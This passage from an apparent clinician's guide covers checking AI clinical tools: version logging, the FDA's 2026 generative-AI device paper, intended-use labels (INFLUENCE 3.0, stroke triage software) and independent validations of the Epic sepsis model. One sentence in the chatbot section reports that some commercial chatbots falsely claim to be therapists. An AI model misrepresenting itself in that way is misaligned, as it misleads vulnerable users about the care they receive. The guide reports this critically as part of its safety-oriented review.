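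That conclusion is an inference, since OpenAI had not confirmed any change. A fault in the experiment's software could also have produced eight results of exactly zero, although the researchers checked the protocol and the model's address. The task was not medical, but a clinician trying to reconstruct a May output in June would have had the same problem whatever the cause, because the recorded name had not changed.

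The most direct clinical test would give successive releases of one model the same patient cases and count the answers that changed. Research on revised clinical guidelines offers some indirect evidence about the other layers. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models updated guidance in the prompt, drawn from 1,709 revised recommendations. Every model recognised revisions more often than it fully applied them. Even for the strongest model, the gap was 20.1 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses, gave a clinically correct answer in 80.2%, and fully incorporated the revision in only 58.5%.

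A supplier's statement that its product "now uses the 2026 guideline" is therefore weak evidence that a given answer follows that guideline. The clinician has to compare the answer with the guideline itself. Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give priority to the revised evidence. The model then kept less outdated content and gave more correct answers, though the number of revisions it fully incorporated did not rise significantly. The prompt alone changed the model's clinical advice, which is a good reason to treat the prompt as part of the version.

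### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce new text, images or other content. The FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance, does not propose a policy change, and does not address whether the agency has legal authority to do what the paper discusses. A clinician therefore cannot say that a supplier has broken a duty by not following it.

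It also concerns few products now in use, since authorised devices based on generative AI are so rare. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives one partial example, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

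In the paper, the FDA separates three ways in which a device can change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists them: the device's developer updates or retrains it, the model keeps changing in use, or the foundation model's developer changes that model. The FDA is considering a range of controls, from a note in the device developer's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. A change control plan could cover some updates, but it requires the device's developer to describe changes in advance. Hall Render sees a tension here, because the developer can hardly describe what another company will do to the foundation model.

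The FDA recognises that a third-party model may determine how a product handles versions, which requests it refuses and how it formats its answers, while the device's developer has limited access to information about the model. The agency would evaluate the finished device and not the foundation model alone, but it asks how device developers could detect and respond to changes in the model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives contracts and technical controls as the FDA's examples.

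The FDA describes three options for monitoring a device after it goes on sale. The developer could periodically repeat the tests that the device passed before authorisation, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for gradual decline in performance. The original test results would serve as a baseline for repeating the tests after any change to the model, the prompt or another component. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

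To deal with limited visibility, it proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information about the model, including its training data, known failures, commitments on updates and whether audit logs are available. A company building a device on the model could then, with permission, refer to the file in its own submission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a maker of gel capsules for medicines, which can tell the FDA what its capsules are made of without telling the drug company.

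A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's developer would still have to show that the device was safe and effective. Clinicians would not see the file, because it is confidential. It might help them indirectly if the FDA refused to authorise devices whose model supplier had not committed to announcing updates, but the agency has not proposed this. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make the files worthwhile.

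The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a federation that includes device makers and foundation model companies, says it wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs, with requirements that rise gradually with risk. It warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around them. It also wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests.

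Sources disagree most sharply over whether to test mainly before or after sale. Innolitics argues for moving most of the effort to after sale, since a study before authorisation covers only one version in one population. The point about versions is fair, but Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper authorisation, and monitoring finds some faults only after patients have been exposed to them. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. Current US quality rules require new checks when a developer changes a device's design, but a generative product may drift without a design change and so never trigger them. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously accepted the idea of less testing before sale in return for more afterwards, but has been reluctant to apply it.

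Views differ on who should monitor AI devices. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring them, Healthcare Dive reported, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups said monitoring was the manufacturers' job, and device companies wanted the FDA to keep to its existing rules. Recovering a version requires both the hospital and the developer, because the hospital knows what the clinician saw and which local settings applied, while the developer knows what it changed and when.

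### What to log when the output appears

Someone who wants to know in June which version produced a January output will usually depend on what the software stored in January. Running the case again is a poor substitute. The developer may have withdrawn the old release, the patient's record will contain newer results, and a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. At the moment of output, the system should store:

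- the patient, the exact time, and the output as the clinician saw it;
- the product, developer and software release, with a separate identifier for the trained model;
- the input values the system used, including any that were missing;
- the score, the threshold and the local settings in force;
- for a language-model product, the full prompt, the documents it retrieved and their dates, the guardrail and orchestration versions, and the foundation model's exact name as its provider reported it.

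Current standards do not guarantee this much. The settings are optional in DICOM, so a hospital that stores only the required fields might be able to establish which release was used but not which threshold.

The best identifier for a trained model is a checksum, a short code that software calculates from the model file. If anyone alters the file, the checksum will almost certainly change, even if the version name stays the same. To save space, a system can store one numbered copy of its prompt and settings and record only that number with each output, provided that nobody can overwrite the copy.

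A dated list of changes is a useful backup, but it can mislead if a hospital installs an update on one ward or server before the others. The hospital should also keep the label and release notes for every version it has used, since the developer's website may offer only the latest. The American College of Radiology (ACR) told the FDA that version updates require reassessment, and that the monitoring database must record each update so that people can interpret any later shift in performance.

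None of this will reveal an unannounced change to a foundation model on another company's servers. Neither the hospital nor the product's developer has the model file, so they can only look for changes in behaviour. In 2024, Innolitics proposed running a fixed set of test cases every night, and asked the FDA whether that would be enough to detect a cloud provider changing a model without notice. If the results shifted from one night to the next, the hospital could date the change to within a day. The test would miss any change that did not affect its cases, and each case would need several runs because a language model's outputs vary. But it is far quicker than a full reassessment. The ACR describes hospitals that take three to six months to bring a new model into use, while the GPT-4o results changed within about a month.

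The system should also log scores that do not trigger an alert. Suppose a patient deteriorates in January, and in June a doctor asks why no warning appeared. If the log shows a score of 0.58, a threshold of 0.60 and a note that the hospital had raised the threshold from 0.50 in December, the doctor can show that the old setting would have flagged the patient, and can raise this with whoever approved the change. If the system stored only its alerts, there would be no entry for that patient.

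## Comparing the intended use with the patient and the task

Once clinicians know the product and version, they can then compare the developer's statement of intended use, on the label for that version, with the patient and the decision at hand. A mismatch gives them a checkable reason to challenge the system. If everything matches, they need a different reason, such as a wrong input.

One example is INFLUENCE 3.0, a Dutch calculator for women who have had surgery for breast cancer. It estimates the five-year risk of the cancer returning in the same breast or nearby lymph nodes (locoregional recurrence) and the five-year risk of a new cancer in the other breast. Doctors and patients use the estimates to decide how often the patient should come for check-ups. The manufacturer's full statement of intended use is in Evidencio's *User manual for the INFLUENCE 3.0* (2026).

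### The parts of an intended use statement

| Part | Question for the clinician | INFLUENCE 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical purpose | What should the output tell me? | The risk of locoregional recurrence and of a new cancer in the other breast |
| Patient population | Is my patient in this group? | Women of 18 or over who have had surgery for invasive breast cancer that has not spread |
| Intended user | Am I one? | Healthcare professionals, not patients on their own |
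| Setting | Are we working in it? | Care in which nobody needs the result immediately |
| Required input | Did the system get the right data? | Age at diagnosis, tumour grade, receptor status and others |
| Role of the output | What may I decide with it? | Follow-up, typically the "time between follow-up meetings" |
| Exclusions | Does any of them apply? | Men, under-18s, hereditary breast cancer, tumour left at the surgical margin and others |

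A clinician has to read more than one page to fill in such a table. Evidencio lists the excluded patients under "Clinical contra-indications", but puts the most important limit on the tool's role among the warnings near the front of the manual: "Do not base treatment decisions on the results of this tool."

An excluded patient may still get an estimate. The INFLUENCE form for women who had drug treatment before surgery accepts only ages 18 to 100, which keeps children out, but it has no field for sex, hereditary cancer or surgical margins. A doctor could enter a man's details and get an estimate that looks like any other.

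Clinicians also need to check how the system defines its inputs. INFLUENCE uses the patient's age at diagnosis, so a doctor who enters the patient's current age at a check-up three years later gets the estimate for a woman who was older at diagnosis.

The intended-use statement must also match the version in use. Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues (2024) explain in *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model* that version 2.0 was unsuitable for women who had drug treatment before surgery, and that they built version 3.0 partly to include them. Version 2.0 also estimates the risk of distant metastases, which version 3.0 does not. A clinician relying on the old manual could object to a proper use of the new version.

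A patient can meet every criterion and still differ from most of the patients whose data were used to develop the model. Völkel, Hueting and colleagues (2021), in *Improved risk estimation of locoregional recurrence, secondary contralateral tumors and distant metastases*, included women with tumours larger than 5 cm when they developed version 2.0, but 98% of their data came from women with smaller tumours. In the data for version 3.0, only about 3% of the 49,631 women who went straight to surgery had tumours in the two most advanced size categories. Evidencio's criteria also don't mention country, although all the data are Dutch. Van Maaren and colleagues want external validation before anyone relies on the model in other populations. A doctor in Spain could therefore have a fair objection to using the model, even for a patient who meets the criteria.

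### Intended use, indications, marketing and local practice

US regulators distinguish a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which are the disease or condition it addresses and the patients it is for. For a stroke alert, the intended use might be to put urgent scans first, and the indication might be a suspected blocked artery in an adult. The distinction helps clinicians word a challenge, because using a tool on the wrong patient calls for a different answer than using it for the wrong job.

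For an FDA-authorised device, the public summary is the best place to look for both. McNamara and colleagues took each product's intended use, inputs and outputs from these summaries. A few summaries were ambiguous, so they also consulted the company's online documentation for those products.

Marketing is a poor substitute for either document. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given "breakthrough designation" to features from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that use generative AI to interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. A clinician who saw that phrase in an advertisement might mistake it for authorisation, but a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, told the outlet that the FDA had not yet authorised any such device.

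Local use can differ from all of these. When UC Davis Health told its nurses what the BioButton sensor could detect, the nurses could not have known whether the developer made the same claim. A hospital's protocols can also change how an output is used, for instance by requiring nurses to start treatment whenever an alert fires. If the developer intended the alert only to prompt an assessment, clinicians should take the challenge to whoever wrote the protocol, since the developer can't change it.

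### When a risk estimate becomes treatment advice

INFLUENCE has also been used outside its intended context. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) cites an example of misuse in which somebody applied the tool to decisions about a patient's first treatment, and inadequate treatment recommendations followed.

Mingels locates the misuse in a 2022 scoping review by Zhao and colleagues of web-based tools that support treatment decisions in breast cancer. For the poor recommendations, Mingels cites a 2023 article by INFLUENCE's developers on the use and misuse of risk prediction tools. Both appeared in the journal *The Breast*. A scoping review surveys tools and does not treat patients, so the error probably occurred in the review itself, when the reviewers mistook a follow-up calculator for a treatment tool. Mingels does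 not describe any patient whose treatment changed, so the case is good evidence that even specialists can misread what a tool is for, but not evidence of harm.

The developers of INFLUENCE ruled out using it for treatment decisions because doctors had chosen the treatments of the women in the data, rather than assigning them at random. The same reason applies to many other risk calculators. For women who went straight to surgery, the INFLUENCE form has a field for chemotherapy. A doctor could switch it from "yes" to "no" and mistake the change in risk for the effect of chemotherapy. But the women who had chemotherapy differed from those who didn't in ways that the model does not capture.

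*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can mislead, using another calculator, PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood pressure drugs, and has a systolic pressure of 120 mm Hg and a cholesterol ratio of 3.5, PREDICT estimated a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the field for blood pressure drugs to "no" lowered the estimate to 11%. People who take these drugs have often been diagnosed with hypertension, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out, so the lower estimate does not mean that she would be safer without the drugs.

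The problem remains even if the model leaves out treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its developers hoped it would identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. If doctors had sent such patients home because of that prediction, the patients would have lost the care that had made their risk low.

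To support a treatment decision, a model should estimate the patient's risk with and without the treatment, using methods that account for why earlier patients received it. Van Geloven and colleagues call this "prediction under interventions". They cite a review of 58 studies of models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. In 11 of the studies, the researchers explicitly aimed to inform decisions about starting ECMO, yet all 58 included only patients who had received it. A developer's stated purpose therefore does not guarantee that a model makes this kind of prediction. Before using a risk score to choose a treatment, a clinician should ask what treatment the patients in the data had received.

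### Triage, detection and diagnosis

In medical imaging, the role of the output often depends on the product's class. The usual abbreviations for these classes start with CAD, for computer-assisted detection, although only some of the products detect anything on the image.

| Class | What the clinician sees | What it supports | If nothing appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | A flag on the whole scan | Reading this scan sooner | The scan still needs a full reading |
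| Detection (CADe) | Marks on parts of the image | A closer look at those parts | The clinician still searches the rest |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | A score or category, without marks across the scan | Judging how suspicious a finding is | The system has offered no assessment |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks, with a score for each mark or for the scan | Finding a lesion and judging it | The clinician still searches the image |
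| Autonomous (CADa) | A result that no clinician has reviewed | Acting on the result as the label directs | The patient has not had the test |

Suppose a radiologist sees a box around a spot on a mammogram. If the box comes from a detection product, it is a prompt to look at the spot, and the radiologist can dismiss it after looking. If it comes from a detection and diagnosis product and carries a suspicion score of 9 out of 10, it is also evidence about whether the spot is cancer, and the radiologist needs a better reason to dismiss it. A triage product would have moved the mammogram up the worklist without drawing a box, so a radiologist who disagreed with the flag could not tell which spot had caused it.

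McNamara and colleagues also measured how common each class is among 104 products. Their count starts in January 2016 and leaves out products that used only older image analysis techniques. Two researchers reviewed each product. Triage products made up 59% of the total and detection products 19%. The products covered 37 diseases and conditions, and the mix of classes varied greatly by condition. All the products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, while those for breast cancer fell into four classes. A radiologist who reads both head scans and mammograms may therefore have to treat similar-looking software in different ways.

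Most products gave a yes-or-no output. More products gave no explanation than gave any one kind, largely because triage products don't offer one. Those that did explain their output usually showed the location of the finding. Five products described the finding in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar images from its training data.

The researchers also note that the main study the FDA requires for a triage product tests the software alone. Such a study can show how often the flag is right, but not whether clinicians who see it make better decisions. The count is three years old, so the proportions may have changed, and it leaves out broader codes for image processing.

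### The FDA's letter about stroke software

The clearest official account of a mismatch between intended and actual use concerns software for large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a large artery in the brain and a common cause of stroke. All of this software belongs to the triage class. It analyses a brain scan and alerts the stroke team if it finds signs of a blockage. Fierce Biotech's *FDA says stroke-spotting AI hasn't replaced doctors yet* names Viz.ai and RapidAI among the companies that sell it.

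On 11 April 2022, the FDA wrote to healthcare providers because real-world use suggested that some of them did not know the intended use of software that checks scans for blocked large vessels in the brain. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) explains that these products only flag scans with suspected findings. They give no diagnostic information and leave every scan in the queue for a physician to read. They cannot rule out a blockage, so a patient whose scan is not flagged may still have a blocked vessel.

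The FDA also warned that a product may not cover every artery in the brain, and said clinicians should know which ones its developer designed and tested it for. If they are unsure, they should check the latest labelling or ask the manufacturer. Relying on the software for a diagnosis, or for an artery it was not designed to assess, could delay or prevent the right diagnosis and lead to injury or death.

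In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that if experienced stroke teams rely too much on a triage tool, it may be because they are trying to do the right thing for the patient under tight time constraints. That seems plausible, because the alert is designed to arrive before anyone has read the scan. For some minutes it may be the only information the team has about the arteries, and the team could easily take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

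The FDA did not name a product, count the cases or describe an injured patient, so its letter is weak evidence of how often misuse happens. In July 2023 the agency added a study to the letter but left its recommendations unchanged. In that study, published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, Kunst and colleagues (2023) tested two products at two stroke centres and compared the results with the figures in the manufacturers' instructions for use. *Automated vessel occlusion software in acute ischemic stroke* (2025), a review in *Stroke*, found a "surprising lack of information" about how the software works, who uses it and how well it performs in practice.

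Because the letter covers the whole class, a clinician can cite it to challenge the argument "there was no flag, so there is no blockage" without knowing which product the hospital uses. Only the question about arteries requires the label for the exact product and version.

### A missing flag in a 15-year-old

In an invented case, a 15-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness on the right side and trouble speaking. A CT scan of the arteries is done within minutes, and the hospital's stroke software raises no flag. A colleague suggests that the scan can wait its turn. The clinician opens the label and compares it with the patient:

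| Part | Label | This case | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical purpose | Flag suspected large vessel occlusion | Suspected stroke | Yes |
| Patient population | Adults | Aged 15 | No |
| Intended user | Stroke specialists and radiologists | Emergency physician | No |
| Setting | Hospitals where a radiologist reads every scan | The same | Yes |
| Required input | CT angiogram with thin slices | CT angiogram, slice thickness unknown | Check |
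| Role of the output | Put urgent scans first | A reason to let a scan wait | No |
| Exclusions | Arteries at the back of the brain | Symptoms suggest an artery at the front | Probably none |

The age limit is worth checking for young adults too. The FDA counts anyone under 22 as a paediatric patient when it regulates devices, so "adults" on an American label may exclude a 20-year-old.

Three of the mismatches weaken the colleague's argument, but the most serious one is about the role of the output. Even if a patient with these symptoms were 60, the absence of a flag would not be a reason to delay reading the scan.

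How far a missing flag lowers the chance of a blockage depends on the software's accuracy in the patient's age group. Suppose that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% in adults, and that the clinician put the chance of a blockage at 30% beforehand. In an adult, a missing flag would lower that chance to about 4.5%. If the sensitivity in adolescents were only 60%, with the same specificity, the chance would be 16%. If the developer tested only adults, nobody knows the true figure for adolescents, so the clinician can't justify any particular number. Even a 4.5% chance would be too high to dismiss, because a missed blockage can cause permanent disability.

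The flag may also be missing for reasons unrelated to the arteries. The software may have rejected the scan because of the patient's age or the slice thickness, or the scan may never have reached it. The alert may have gone to a phone that was switched off. In all these cases the chance of a blockage is still 30%. Before drawing any conclusion, the clinician should find out whether the software analysed the scan. The archive administrator may know, or the product's status page may show it.

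A clinician can challenge the software briefly, without having to prove that it is wrong. For example, they could say, "This software is for adults and only sorts the queue. The patient is 15 and has signs of a stroke, so we need a radiologist to read the scan now."

If the software had raised a flag, the age mismatch would have mattered much less. The flag would have been less reliable than in an adult, but the right response would still have been an immediate reading, and a false alarm would have taken only a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

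### Using a system outside its label

Some uses outside the label are reasonable. BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software used for patients* points out that clinicians in the United States remain free to use medical products beyond the labelled indication. The case for doing so is strongest when the alternatives are worse. For example, a children's hospital may find that no product for a certain task is labelled for children, and a tool tested in adults may still help if staff check every result.

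Clinicians and developers may disagree about who should enforce the limits. Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Some experts thought it safest to build the limits into the software, for example by blocking predictions for patients outside its scope. The clinicians were divided. One wanted to leave the judgement to the clinician, observing that some people of 72 function better than their age suggests while some in their sixties function like people of 80. Opinions on pop-up warnings were also mixed, because clinicians expected colleagues to tire of them and stop reading.

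The clinician's argument is convincing for a limit such as an age cut-off, where a patient just outside the limit may be very similar to those just inside. The argument doesn't work for every limit, so the first extra check is to find out why the developer set the limit.

INFLUENCE's lower age limit of 18 probably reflects a lack of data, since breast cancer is so rare in children. The tool also excludes hereditary breast cancer, because Van Maaren and colleagues had no data on genetic predisposition or family history, which are known to affect the risk of cancer in the other breast. It therefore probably underestimates that risk for a woman with a harmful BRCA mutation, and a doctor who relied on it could schedule her check-ups too far apart. The ban on treatment decisions is stricter, because clinical experience cannot turn a comparison between different groups of women into an estimate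 of a treatment's effect.

If the reason for the limit doesn't rule out the use, the clinician should look for evidence in similar patients. A published validation is best, but a hospital can also run the system on past cases with known outcomes, without showing the results to treating staff. Twenty cases can reveal a gross failure, but they can't establish that the system is safe, because a system that misses none of 20 known cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%.

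The clinician next checks whether somebody will catch an error before it reaches the patient. An unlabelled use that prompts an extra scan is easier to justify than one that cancels a scan. A second source that doesn't depend on the system, such as a full reading by a radiologist, makes the use safer still, provided the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the output.

Finally, the clinician should record that the use was outside the label, why it seemed justified and what else supported the decision. If such uses become routine, the hospital should approve the practice and track its results rather than rely on one clinician's judgement. Otherwise a colleague may later see the system used in children every day and assume that the developer intended it for them.

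### General-purpose chatbots

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are harder to check because they are built for almost any task and seldom come with a statement of their clinical purpose, patient group and role in the decision. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told the outlet that she considers them one of the more dangerous applications of generative AI in health.

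The company's terms of use are the nearest thing to a label, and a clinician should check what they permit and forbid. A ban on medical use works like an exclusion and is a strong ground for a challenge. An instruction to consult a professional is much less informative, because it doesn't establish what the product can do when the user is a professional. Terms can differ between personal and business accounts, and companies can change them, so the clinician should save the terms that applied to the account on the day of the output.

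A chatbot's intended use can be found only in the company's documents, not in what the chatbot writes about itself. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

Products sold for healthcare are more likely to have a stated task, though often a modest one. According to the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman, most generative AI tools on the market are limited to uses that don't trigger device regulation, such as administrative work or follow-up under established guidelines. If a company sells a tool to summarise records, a doctor who asks it for a diagnosis is using it beyond its stated purpose, even if the answer is fluent.

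The same applies to consumer products that patients bring to an appointment. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that analyses the user's data and makes wellness recommendations. The company said the feature needed no submission to the FDA. If a patient with diabetes wants to change an insulin dose because of such a recommendation, the doctor can object that the recommendation is general wellness advice without first considering whether it is correct.

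When a company has stated no medical purpose for its product, a clinician can't argue that the patient falls outside that purpose or that the product performs worse than promised, but can still challenge the answer it gave. Suppose a colleague proposes a drug dose that came from a chatbot. The clinician can check the dose against the hospital's formulary and the patient's kidney function, and ask what the colleague typed in, since a prompt that left out kidney function could explain a wrong dose. The clinician can also ask who approved the chatbot for this task. If nobody did, the colleague has to justify the dose from other sources.

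## Judging the stated performance and its gaps

When a patient fits the intended use, the next thing to check is whether the developer's accuracy figures apply to that patient. A label might state that a sepsis model has an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83 and nothing more. To use that number in an argument about one alert, a clinician needs the answers to six questions:

1. What did the model predict, and how far ahead? A warning of sepsis at some point in the stay calls for closer watching, while a warning of sepsis within four hours may call for treatment now.
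2. How did the testers decide who really had the condition (the reference standard)?
3. Which patients did they test it on, and whom did they leave out?
4. At which threshold did they measure sensitivity and specificity, and does this hospital use the same one?
5. How many hospitals took part, and did anyone independent of the developer run the test?
6. What were the results in patients of this age and sex, on this kind of ward?

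The Epic sepsis model is a good practice example because independent researchers have tested both of its versions, and the performance figures changed a great deal depending on the answers to the clinician's questions.

### The 2021 validation of the Epic sepsis model

Epic built its original sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by June 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan Medical School published what they described as its first independent validation. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes a retrospective study of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (about 7%).

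Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also gives the results at the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range. Sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and positive predictive value was 12%. The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, which is perhaps the best measure of what the model added to the staff's own monitoring.

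Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to the issues raised by the first two questions on the list. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Testing a model this way counts it as correct when it flags patients whom clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. A clinician who finds a similar gap should therefore compare the definitions before accusing a developer of overstating its results.

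Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it requires, and that they had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. The point about the threshold is not very convincing, because a higher one would have raised the share of missed cases above two-thirds and left the AUC at 0.63, since the AUC covers all thresholds. The point about tuning is harder to dismiss, and the tests of the revised model are relevant to it.

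A second Michigan study, in 2024, examined how much of the model's remaining accuracy came from the doctors. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the order enters the record, where a model can use it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before any tests or treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Clinicians therefore have reason to check when an alert was raised. If the original model raised it after the team had ordered cultures, the alert may only reflect the team's own suspicion, so it is not an independent second opinion.

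### How often an alert from the original model is right

With the sensitivity and specificity from 2021, anyone can work out how many alerts would be correct in a hospital with more or less sepsis than Michigan. For 10,000 patients:

| | Sepsis in 7% | Sepsis in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| Flagged, with sepsis (33%) | 231 | 66 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,300 | 9,800 |
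| Flagged, without sepsis (17%) | 1,581 | 1,666 |
| All flagged | 1,812 | 1,732 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 4% |

(The study's own figure was 12% because the exact rate of sepsis was 6.6%.) The second hospital has less than a third as much sepsis but almost as many alerts, so its staff could not notice the difference from the number of alerts alone.

A clinician at the first hospital can fairly say that about seven in eight of these alerts are false, and that an alert alone is weak evidence for any treatment that carries a risk. A 13% chance of sepsis is ample reason to examine the patient, but a poor reason to give large volumes of fluid to someone whose kidneys are failing.

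The absence of an alert is also weak evidence, so it gives a doctor almost no reason to wait. If a doctor put a patient's chance of sepsis at 30% after an examination, an alert from this model would raise it to about 45%, and no alert would lower it only to about 26%.

The same numbers do not rule out sepsis in this patient, since the alert raises the estimated chance from 7% to 13%. They also do not show that the hospital should switch the alerts off, because finding one case among eight patients may be worth the effort. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which sepsis alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. That analysis covered many systems, and the association may partly reflect other improvements that hospitals made at the same time, but it is a reason not to treat a low positive predictive value as proof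 that an alert is useless.

### What later evaluations found for the revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a different type of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic developed it using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The 2021 figures are therefore current only for hospitals that still use the original.

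Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, without showing staff the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the standard copy, with no local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

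| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 60% | 83% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 60% | 88% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 60% | 94% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 60% | 96% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 9 | 82% | 81% | 11% | 0.89 |
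| Tufts Medicine | 3.3% | 25 | 62% | 88% | 14.5% | 0.86 |

The sensitivity is the same in the first four rows because Wong and colleagues chose the threshold that gave 60% at each site. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. A patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, so a score means little without the hospital's threshold. Dutta and colleagues also note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and that no more than half of the flagged patients were true cases at any threshold.

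The Tufts result weakens Epic's 2021 defence that the model performed poorly because it had not been tuned. An untuned copy of version 2 had an AUC of 0.86, well within the range of the tuned copies, so the redesign probably accounts for more of the improvement than local tuning does. The hospitals and methods differed, though, and none of these studies compared tuned and untuned copies on the same patients.

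Version 2 also depends less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop in the AUC for Sepsis-3, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

A clinician could still misread most of the figures in the table. The 14.5% at Tufts, for example, counts each hospitalisation once, however many alerts the patient had. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and clinicians have to respond to an alert at a particular moment. Tuttle and colleagues found that sepsis followed within eight hours of only 4% of high scores, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell to 0.62 on this measure. Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35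 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to catch one at any time in the stay. A supplier can correctly quote the per-patient figure, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether to start antibiotics after an alert.

Measured performance also depends on the reference standard. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 for the one used in public health surveillance. The positive predictive value ranged from 6% to about 11%. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to records, they count only patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics, so if staff missed a case altogether, the study would record a correct alert on that patient as false.

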